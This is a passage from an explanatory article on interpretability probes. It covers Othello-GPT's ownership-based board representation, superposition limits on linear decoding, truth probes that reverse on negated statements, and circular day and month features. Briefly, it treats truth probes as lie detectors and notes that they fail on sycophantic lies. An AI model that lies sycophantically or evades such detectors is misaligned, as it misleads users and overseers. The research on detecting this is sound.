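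The formula also explains how badly the linear probe did. A linear probe can still identify empty squares, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. If it got every empty square right and guessed at random between black and white on the rest, it would be right on about 53% + 23.5%, or 76%, of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, put its accuracy at about 75%, a little lower than Li and colleagues did. They then kept the same network and changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty":

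| Probe accuracy | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old ones.

Ownership is also a more natural variable than colour for this network, which predicts moves for both sides. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. If you swap every colour on the board, black's legal moves become white's. A network that stored each disc's colour would have to learn the same rules twice or convert colour to ownership first.

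### Why the nonlinear explanation lost

The linear explanation predicts that adding one fixed vector to the network's activations should change the owner of a square. If the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear way, there would be no reason to expect this to work. Nanda and colleagues repeated Li's intervention, but instead of using gradient descent, they added the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11.

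Nanda had also trained separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns, and each was nearly perfect on its own turns. If ownership was the right variable, a probe trained to find black discs on black's turns should also find white discs on white's turns. It did this fairly well, though less accurately in the corners. The two probes' directions were almost exact opposites, so they cancelled out when Li and colleagues trained a single probe on both kinds of turn.

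A third piece of evidence, independent of the board probes, comes from the network's attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, as we would expect if the network calculates the board in terms of ownership.

The board representation does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. It may use shortcuts when the board is nearly full. Interventions late in the game still worked, however, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

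The relabelling can be defended against the charge that it was the kind of escape Lee and colleagues warn about. Redefining a feature can be a way to cheat, since any direction in activation space defines some variable that a linear probe can read perfectly. But the rules of the game give "mine" its meaning, and someone could have proposed the relabelling from those rules without seeing any activations. The same relabelling also had to work for all 60 playable squares, and it led to predictions about interventions and reversed probes that could have failed.

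Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Li's. The network does encode colour nonlinearly, in the sense that colour is a nonlinear function of two things it encodes linearly. They rejected the further claim that its representation of the board is nonlinear. They also doubt that there is always a fact about which variable is the natural one. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

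### Later studies of the same network

Two papers from 2026 re-examined Othello-GPT. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg asked how well one could predict the board while ignoring that discs change colour. A classifier given only who had placed each disc got 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe got 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flipped discs. With "mine" and "theirs" labels, the same kind of classifier got 81% and the linear probe got 99%. The relabelled probe must therefore be detecting the effects of the flips, which are the hard part of the problem.

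Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, also got 99% with linear probes. They then asked whether the 192 directions (three for each of 64 squares) had anything in common. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states, and calculates the score for square s having state c as

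$$r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

Here B is a table of numbers that the probe computes linearly from the activation, so each score is still a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The new probe matched the 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters. The vectors it learned for the squares partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours in vector space were also its neighbours on the board. Probes trained on two kinds of artificial data showed much less of this structure.

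Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's result suggests that a linear direction for every square doesn't fully describe how the network represents the board, since the directions are related to each other. They don't claim that the network itself uses separate vectors for squares and states. Viégas and Wattenberg also co-wrote the original paper reporting a nonlinear representation, and they now describe the network as having "known linear representations".

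Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared the internal representations of seven language models trained on Othello, without using board probes. The models had learned very similar features. This supports the claim that such models learn the layout of the board, but it doesn't show whether they represent a piece as "black" or as "mine".

### Superposition

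In the Othello case, the probe was trained to predict the wrong variable. Interference between features in superposition can also make a linear probe fail, even when it is trained on the right variable.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through the smallest possible example, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network gives them opposite directions, so the activation is the single number

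$$h = x_1 - x_2.$$

This is a linear code, since each feature adds its own fixed vector. A simple nonlinear decoder can recover the features by taking the positive part of h as x₁ and the negative part as x₂. It is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is zero. If each feature is active with probability p, the decoder explains a fraction R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 0.99 when p = 0.01.

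The best linear decoder never gets above 0.5. Half of the variation in h comes from x₂, and multiplying h by a constant can't remove it. Making the features rarer doesn't help either.

In this example, a linear probe does badly only if it has to predict the feature's value. A linear classifier that labels x₁ as active whenever h is above one half is wrong only when both features are active, just like the nonlinear decoder. With many features, a threshold no longer avoids the problem.

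### Storing features linearly and reading them linearly

Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng study the general case in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the sum of feature vectors that Elhage and colleagues described, written here as

$$h = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_ma_m.$$

There are m features. The number zᵢ, between −1 and 1, is the strength of feature i, and aᵢ is the vector that stores it. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its strength to within some tolerance ε:

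$$|b_i \cdot h - z_i| < \varepsilon.$$

Substituting the first formula into the second shows that the probe's output contains an interference term zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) for every other active feature j. Each term may be tiny, but their sum can be large. Scaling up the activation doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes.

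Suppose that at most k of the m features are active at once. The question is how many dimensions d the network needs.

- If any decoder is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few active parts from a small number of measurements. One decoder that works looks for the set of strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation.
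- If the decoder has to be linear, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and the network needs at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k). The constants of proportionality depend on ε.

The first linear bound comes from choosing the feature vectors at random. In enough dimensions, random vectors overlap by less than ε/k, so k active features can't interfere by more than ε in total. The proof of the lower bound shows that if d is too small, some feature has at least 2k others that each interfere with its probe by more than ε/k. At least k of these interfere in the same direction, so the probe's error exceeds ε when k of them are active together.

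The table below gives the values of these formulas for a million features, using natural logarithms and setting all the constants to 1.

| Features active at once (k) | Any decoder: k log(m/k) | Linear decoder, necessary: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Linear decoder, sufficient: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

These numbers mainly show how fast the requirements grow, since the real constants could be quite different. Increasing the number of active features from 10 to 20 slightly less than doubles the number of dimensions required for an unrestricted decoder, but multiplies the number required for a linear one by about three or four. The constants can also be large. With 10 active features and a tolerance of one half, the random construction in the proof guarantees success only at about 22,000 dimensions, though a better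 arrangement might need fewer.

A network with a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions could therefore store features linearly that no set of linear probes can read reliably. The gap remains when the features are yes-or-no and each probe has a threshold, because the same lower bound applies. The bound also applies to a single layer of neurons with a standard activation function, so the network's next layer has the same limit as the researcher's probe. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng leave two-layer decoders as an open problem.

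These are worst-case bounds, however. They require every probe to work for every possible combination of k active features, while a real probe only has to do well on typical inputs. If a linear probe scores 60%, the theorem shows that the feature could still be stored linearly, but not that superposition caused the low score.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a large failure of this kind in experiments where the true features were known. With 10,000 features, linear probes trained on the true feature values still recovered them poorly, scoring below 0.1 on a correlation measure. A sparse decoder, which looks for a small set of active features that would produce the activation, scored at least 0.83 and reached at least 97% accuracy on a related classification task. The tests used combinations of features unlike those in the training data.

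### Telling these explanations from a nonlinear code

If a linear probe failed because it was trained on the wrong variable, relabelling the data with the right one should make linear decoding work. The researcher has to be able to define the new variable without referring to the activations, and should be able to derive further predictions from it. In the Othello network, adding the "mine" vector should make a disc black on black's turn and white on white's turn. If the network instead had a direction for "black", adding that vector would change the colour in the same way on every turn.

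If the problem is superposition, relabelling won't help, but a sparse decoder should succeed. The decoder should learn its directions from the activations alone, or from a different set of inputs, and then recover the feature on new inputs. If it were trained on the labels, it would be just another flexible nonlinear probe, and its success would be weak evidence of superposition. Under superposition, the linear probe should also make most of its mistakes when many other features are active, and few when the feature appears almost alone. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a code based on the product of two coordinates. Interventions should also have different effects in the two cases. Adding aᵢ to an activation that stores features linearly always increases feature i by the same amount, whereas in a product code the effect of changing one coordinate depends on the sign of the other.

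The sparse decoder is the harder test to run on a real language model, because nobody knows the model's true feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes how researchers try to learn them from the activations, but *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that the directions sparse autoencoders learned were substantially wrong, and that using a better decoder with the same directions didn't help. An older method of learning the directions beat linear probes, but it worked only up to about 1,000 features. If a sparse decoder fails on a language model, the model may be using a nonlinear code, or the decoder may have the wrong directions.

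## Adding a second direction: truth probes that failed on negated statements

The Othello probe failed on the same kind of data that Li and colleagues had trained it on. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true did well on plain statements but often did worse than guessing on statements containing "not". Researchers settled on an explanation that adds a second direction and keeps the probe linear.

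### Worse than guessing

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested a kind of truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had recently introduced. Each probe was a nonlinear neural network with four layers. Its input was an activation from one of three late layers of LLaMA 30b, Meta's 60-layer language model. Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a topic they had left out of training.

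They also wrote negated versions of some statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" for "The earth orbits the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, with some negations in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
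| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, with some negations in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

In the rows with negations in training, the training data contained the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements from the other topic, but the probes still did only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data. A probe could reach a low loss while fitting them poorly.

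Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in the training data, much as an image classifier might learn to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. One property they suggested was "true and contains no negation". But a probe that detected this property would label every negated statement false and get about half of them right, not 37%. For accuracy to fall that far below chance, the probe's output must be negatively correlated with truth on negated statements.

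They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS takes pairs of a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe that gives one a probability near 1 and the other near 0. The resulting probes were right 50–57% of the time. At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so they had mostly learned to detect "not". Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that CCS is unreliable when the pairs don't isolate a single feature. A statement and its negation differ in both truth and polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated).

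### The two-direction equation

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth affects a model's activations along two directions. Their equation approximates the activation for statement j in dataset i, where each dataset covers one topic in one polarity:

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

- μᵢ is the average activation for the dataset.
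- τᵢⱼ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false.
- pᵢ is +1 if the dataset's statements are affirmative and −1 if they are negated.
- t_G is the general truth direction, which works the same way for both polarities.
- t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction, whose contribution changes sign under negation.

The product τp is +1 when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore both have τp = +1, although only the first is true.

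Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements they differ along t_G − t_P. Suppose t_G has length 1, t_P has length 1.2, and the two are perpendicular. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn the direction t_G + t_P, because nothing in its training data separates the two parts. After subtracting each dataset's average, its scores are:

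| Statement | τ | p | Position along t_G and t_P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.2) | 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.2) | −1 − 1.44 = −2.44 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.2) | 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.2) | −1 + 1.44 = 0.44 |

A negated statement's score is −0.44 times its truth value, so the probe labels both negated statements backwards. A probe that used only t_G would label all four statements correctly.

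In general, the score for a negated statement is its truth value times (|t_G|² − |t_P|²). The probe reverses the labels of negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G, performs at chance if they are equally long, and works if t_G is longer. Real activations also vary for other reasons, so accuracy doesn't fall to zero. If normally distributed noise lowers the probe's accuracy in this example to 82% on affirmative statements, its accuracy on negated ones should be about 43%. This shows that a reversal can produce accuracy only slightly below chance, but the resemblance to Levinstein and Herrmann's numbers doesn't confirm the equation, because the lengths here are only illustrative.

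### What the equation predicts

Part of the equation is true by construction, because any two vectors can be written as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, where t_G is half their sum and t_P is half their difference. With only one topic in two polarities, the two-direction equation would therefore fit whatever the network did.

The claim that two directions are enough becomes substantive when the same two have to work for many topics. Bürger and colleagues used six topics, each with affirmative and negated statements, which gives twelve difference vectors between true and false statements. If these vectors were unrelated, they would need twelve dimensions.

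The equation also makes a useful prediction only if t_G isn't zero. If it were zero, the truth direction for negated statements would be the exact opposite of the one for affirmative statements, and truth would be the product of τp and p. Recovering it would be the same XOR problem as recovering a disc's colour in Othello, which no linear probe could solve, whatever its training data. Training a linear probe on both polarities therefore directly tests whether a second direction or a nonlinear code explains the failure on negated statements.

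Linear probes passed this test. Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional subspace in four language models (Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B). In their conference abstract, they reported 95% accuracy on simple statements and 82% on more complex lies told by the models. In their slides, they gave 93.8% for a linear classifier on 52 such scenarios. They also reported reasonably good generalisation to statement types missing from the training data, including German translations and sentences joined with "and" or "or".

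Marks and Tegmark also tested whether probes transfer between topics. They trained linear probes on affirmative and negated statements about cities, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes reached 96% and 99% accuracy in two sizes of model. Garg later trained a classifier on the wording of the same city statements, without using any activations, and it got 50% on the translations, so the probes can't have been relying on word patterns of that kind.

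*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect reversal gives 0. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, t_G, scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so they pointed more than 90 degrees apart. If those two directions were equally long, t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

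Vicidomini then took pairs of true and false statements in both polarities and looked for the main direction in the differences between their activations, without labeling which pairs contained negations. This direction was almost parallel to t_P, with a cosine of 0.959, compared with 0.157 for t_G. The equation predicts this when t_P is longer than t_G. Schouten and Bloem also replicated the shared subspace for truth and polarity with a method that solves for the directions directly. Later work has reused tools from *Truth is Universal*. For example, *Social Priors* (2026) uses its truth direction to measure beliefs in a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

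### Layers and models

The balance between the two directions changes across the layers of a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but the probes began to work in the middle layers.

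Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. After that, t_G explained more than t_P. This roughly fits the equation, which implies that a probe trained on affirmative statements should stop reversing negated ones at about the point where t_G becomes longer than t_P.

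These results support the equation but limit what we can conclude from it about truth in general. Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing. A natural interpretation is that early layers represent the association between Paris and France, and later layers incorporate the "not". A researcher who looked only at layer 7 could easily conclude that the model had no general representation of truth, and someone who looked only at a late layer might miss t_P.

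The pattern also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attributed the failures to the weaker models rather than to the probes. Model weakness may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann saw reversals even in the late layers of LLaMA 30b, which is older than any of these models. But a model could still have a general direction, shorter than t_P, even if probes trained on affirmative statements fail to transfer.

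### The repaired probe is still linear

The probe that works on both polarities and the probe trained only on affirmative statements are both linear. The first uses a different direction because its training data included negated statements. Nonlinearity didn't help the four-layer probes that failed, as expected, since training only on affirmative statements gives a nonlinear probe no more evidence about negation than a linear one. Bao and colleagues found negligible differences between linear and nonlinear probes in the more capable models.

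The case is also weaker evidence for multidimensional features than the phrase "two-dimensional subspace" suggests. When half of the statements in each polarity are true, τ and τp vary independently, so t_G and t_P can be two one-dimensional features by Engels and colleagues' definition. When a truth probe fails, it makes sense to vary the training data before trying a more flexible probe. Similarly, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a single linear boundary on more than 40 datasets and found that the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

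### A third or fourth direction

Truth probes also fail on statements that don't involve negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes transfer well between most kinds of truth, such as empirical, logical and ethical, but fail on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lies. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions became unreliable when checking a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic. A defender of the linear picture could add a direction for each of these failures.

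Adding directions without limit would make the hypothesis untestable. Suppose statements differ in three yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are negated, compound or sycophantic. This gives eight kinds of statement, each with its own difference between true and false. One general direction and seven others, whose signs flip according to different combinations of the properties, can reproduce any eight differences exactly. A third direction is therefore informative only if it also works on kinds of statement that the researcher did not use to find it.

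Training on every kind of statement that caused a failure has the same weakness. Let t₁ to tₙ be the truth directions for n kinds of statement. A single probe w works for all of them, apart from noise, if

$$w \cdot t_1 = w \cdot t_2 = \dots = w \cdot t_n = 1.$$

These equations have a solution whenever the n directions are linearly independent, which is easy to satisfy in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains together and recovered strong performance, which they take to confirm that general truth directions exist. They are right that poor transfer between two domains doesn't refute a general direction. But a direction could work for every domain in the training data even if the model represented truth separately in each one. In their interventions, domain-specific directions also steered the models more effectively than general ones,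 which is some reason to be cautious about their conclusion.

Ying and colleagues ran a test that could have failed. They compared the directions of probes trained on different domains, using a version of cosine similarity that accounts for the spread of the activations. This similarity predicted how well a probe trained on one domain would work on another, with an R² of 0.98. A researcher who adds a direction could use the same approach to predict which transfers should now succeed and which should still fail.

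Adding a direction has also failed to help in such tests. Vicidomini first proposed that a second direction turned truth into an angle in a plane. He retracted the idea when the angle separated true from false affirmative statements slightly worse than a single direction did, at 0.928 against 0.938. The same study argues that truth takes up more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts, because a full linear probe then outperforms the study's single direction by more. That argument is weaker because a linear probe for true or false also uses only one direction, so the gap may just mean that the study's method picked a worse one.

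Statements joined by "and" or "or" test whether the two-direction equation holds without a third direction. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested them on these compound statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did better than chance on both kinds, though "or" was harder on three of the topics. Double negation would be a sharper test. "It is not false that Paris is in France" contains two negations that cancel out. At a layer where a probe trained only on affirmative statements reverses true and false on ordinary negations, it should get this sentence right if t_P tracks meaning, and wrong if t_P responds only to the presence of a negative word.

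## Circular features for days and months

The two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found can still count as two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues looked for features that cannot be split into one-dimensional ones, and found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Researchers sometimes cite these circles to explain why a linear probe failed, but whether a circle can explain the failure depends on which linear probe they used.

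### Splitting a feature into parts

Researchers can turn any two one-dimensional features into a two-dimensional one by listing them together, so they need a way to exclude combinations that have nothing to do with each other. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent.
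- **Mixture:** on some of the inputs b is always zero, so those points lie in a space with fewer dimensions, and they do not overlap with the rest. An example is a representation with one direction for each language a token could be in, since only one of these is active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if neither kind of split is possible. Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

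$$S(f) = \min I(a; b),$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one part reveals about the other. For a two-dimensional feature, they try 1,000 rotations and keep the lowest value. A high index means that no rotation makes the parts independent.

The mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c} \Pr\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

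In two dimensions, this finds the thin strip that contains the most points. With ε = 0.1, the strip extends on each side of a line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. In tests on artificial data, the best strip held 36% of the points for a feature made from a line and a cloud, and 18% for an irreducible feature.

The mixture index is awkward for days of the week because there are only seven. If the activations for each day form a tight cluster, a line through two clusters contains two-sevenths of the data, or 29%. Taken literally, the definition would count seven exact points as a mixture, even if they formed a perfect circle. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the softened definition makes reducibility a matter of degree, and possibly subjective.

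They also revised the superposition hypothesis to allow for such features. An activation is now the sum

$$x = V_1f_1 + V_2f_2 + \dots,$$

where each fᵢ is a low-dimensional irreducible feature and each Vᵢ is a table of numbers that places it in its own subspace, almost perpendicular to the others. If every feature has one dimension, this is the sum that Elhage and colleagues described. The number of planes that fit can still grow exponentially with the size of the activation, but in the construction that Engels and colleagues used to prove this, the exponent is a quarter of what it is for single directions. They therefore expected models to use extra dimensions only for concepts that need them. This is suggestive rather than proved, because there is a large gap between their construction and the upper limit.

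### How the circles were found

Engels and colleagues did not begin with a list of days. They started from the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. If a model stores a feature in a plane, an autoencoder with many directions to spare should put several of them in that plane, where some will be close together. This suggests a way to search:

1. Group the dictionary's directions by how closely they point the same way.
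2. Rebuild each activation using only the directions in one group, ignoring activations for which none of them is active.
3. Plot the rebuilt points along their principal components (the perpendicular directions in which they vary most) and look for shapes that do not reduce to simpler ones.

Researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, into 1,000 groups and looked at roughly 500 of the groups. Three contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. The circles appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which changed the circle's radius, so the full shape was more like a cone.

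In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 groups. They again found circles for days and months, but no other obvious examples. On these circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

Engels and colleagues then ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the indices differently put them 8th, 12th and 105th, respectively. The indices therefore agree reasonably well with the researchers' selection by eye. They are less useful for detecting features, since a high score doesn't guarantee an interpretable one. Engels and colleagues did not know whether they had found so few clear examples because such features are rare or because their method misses most of them.

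### Which linear probe fails on a circle

Suppose a model stores the days at seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day k has coordinates

$$x = \cos(2\pi k/7), \qquad y = \sin(2\pi k/7).$$

A linear probe with one output has to predict k from a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant. The best least-squares fit is 3 − x − 2.08y, which gives these predictions:

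| Day | Correct number | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 | +2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 | −0.80 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 | +0.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 | +0.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 | −2.00 |

The probe explains about 66% of the variance, but after rounding it gets only three days right. Its worst errors are on Sunday and Monday, on either side of the break in the numbering. Starting the count on another day would move these errors to the new break.

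As with the hours on a clock face, a linear probe with two outputs recovers the day exactly, and so does a linear classifier with one output per day. The classifier can score day j as

$$\cos(2\pi j/7)\,x + \sin(2\pi j/7)\,y.$$

The correct day scores 1, the days on either side score 0.62, and the others score less. A yes-or-no linear probe can also pick out the weekend or any other run of consecutive days. It can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday using this plane alone, because no straight line separates them from the other four days.

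Something similar happens in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the model additions such as "327+471=" and trained probes to predict the first digit of its answer. A one-output linear probe did badly at all 26 layers. A circular probe, which computes two weighted sums and converts them to an angle, reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers, as did a ten-way linear classifier and a nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units. A researcher who had tried only the one-output and nonlinear probes might well have concluded that Gemma encodes digits nonlinearly.

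*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) used circular probes to read the digits of numbers and found linear probes less effective. It describes this result as consistent with evidence that some features have nonlinear representations. But a circular probe is a linear map followed by a fixed formula, so its advantage over a probe with one output would not show that the representation is nonlinear.

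A circular probe can also succeed when there is no circle. The calculation for seven days assumes that their activations differ only within one plane. If the seven average activations span six dimensions, a weighted sum can match any seven numbers, so even the one-output probe will work. For the same reason, two weighted sums can place the days around a circle in any order. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' circular probe is therefore fairly weak evidence that Gemma arranges digits in a circle. On worded arithmetic problems, the probe was also less accurate than the ten-way linear classifier, at about 85% against 92%. Sun and colleagues' plots of the principal components are better evidence, because those components don't depend on the labels.

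In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah responded to the first version of Engels and colleagues' paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, by distinguishing linear features from one-dimensional ones. He also described a shape that a linear feature with several dimensions can take, in which each point on a circle defines a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along a ray makes the feature more intense, and moving to another ray changes its meaning. Such a feature is like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray, none of which is special. The cone in GPT-2 fits this description well, because its radius measures intensity.

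Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. They changed "Linear" in the title to "One-Dimensionally Linear" for the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, and described their result as a refinement of the one-dimensional hypothesis. The circles are evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against linear decoding.

### What the circle hypothesis ruled out

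Earlier researchers had found circles in small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Someone could therefore have predicted circles for days and months before seeing any plots. The hypothesis is that the model places the days in order around a circle in one plane and uses that plane to answer questions about them. When Engels and colleagues proposed it, these results would have counted against it:

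- **The days are in the wrong order.** Seven points can go around a circle in 360 different orders, treating rotations and mirror images as the same, and only one is the order of the calendar. For the twelve months, there are about 20 million.
- **The week has two ends.** On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be the furthest apart. On the circle, they have to be neighbours.
- **A two-output linear probe fails on new prompts.** This would suggest that the code is nonlinear, or that the information isn't there.
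- **Changing the point in the plane doesn't change the answer.** The plane might then contain the day without the model using it.
- **Moving the point towards or away from the centre changes the day.** The angle would then not be enough to identify the day.

The hypothesis allows the days to be unevenly spaced around the circle, and the points between them need not represent anything. It also doesn't specify how the model gets from one day to another. The model might rotate the point, or it might treat the circle as seven labelled positions and look up the answer.

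### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each of the seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts, and the same procedure for months gave 144. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right day or month a higher score than the others.

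| Model | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 (14%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |

GPT-2 had clear circles for both days and months but did no better than guessing on arithmetic problems with days and months, so a circle in the activations does not guarantee that a model can do arithmetic with it. Llama and Mistral also had circles in their activations for the starting day or month. They could solve these problems but not the same sums in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

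Mistral's mistakes are roughly what one would expect if it were using a circle imprecisely. On 18 of the 19 month problems it got wrong, it named a month next to the correct one, and 13 of its 18 mistakes on day problems were also off by one. However, nearly all of these answers were one step too early, and a model that counted along a list and stopped too soon would make the same errors.

### Moving the day around the circle

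The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Engels and colleagues reduced the activation at the starting day, for example "Monday", to its five main principal components. They then trained a linear probe to output the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle.

To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation's position in the plane to the point for Friday and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. Without this averaging, other parts of the activation might have continued to tell the model that the day was Monday. They did this for every prompt and every alternative starting day or month, which came to 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months at each layer. They compared the results with three baselines:

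- replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day
- replacing only the five principal components and leaving the rest alone
- replacing the whole activation with the average

They measured success by the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the answer the new day should produce, so lower is better. In the early layers of both models, changing the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five components. The effect disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

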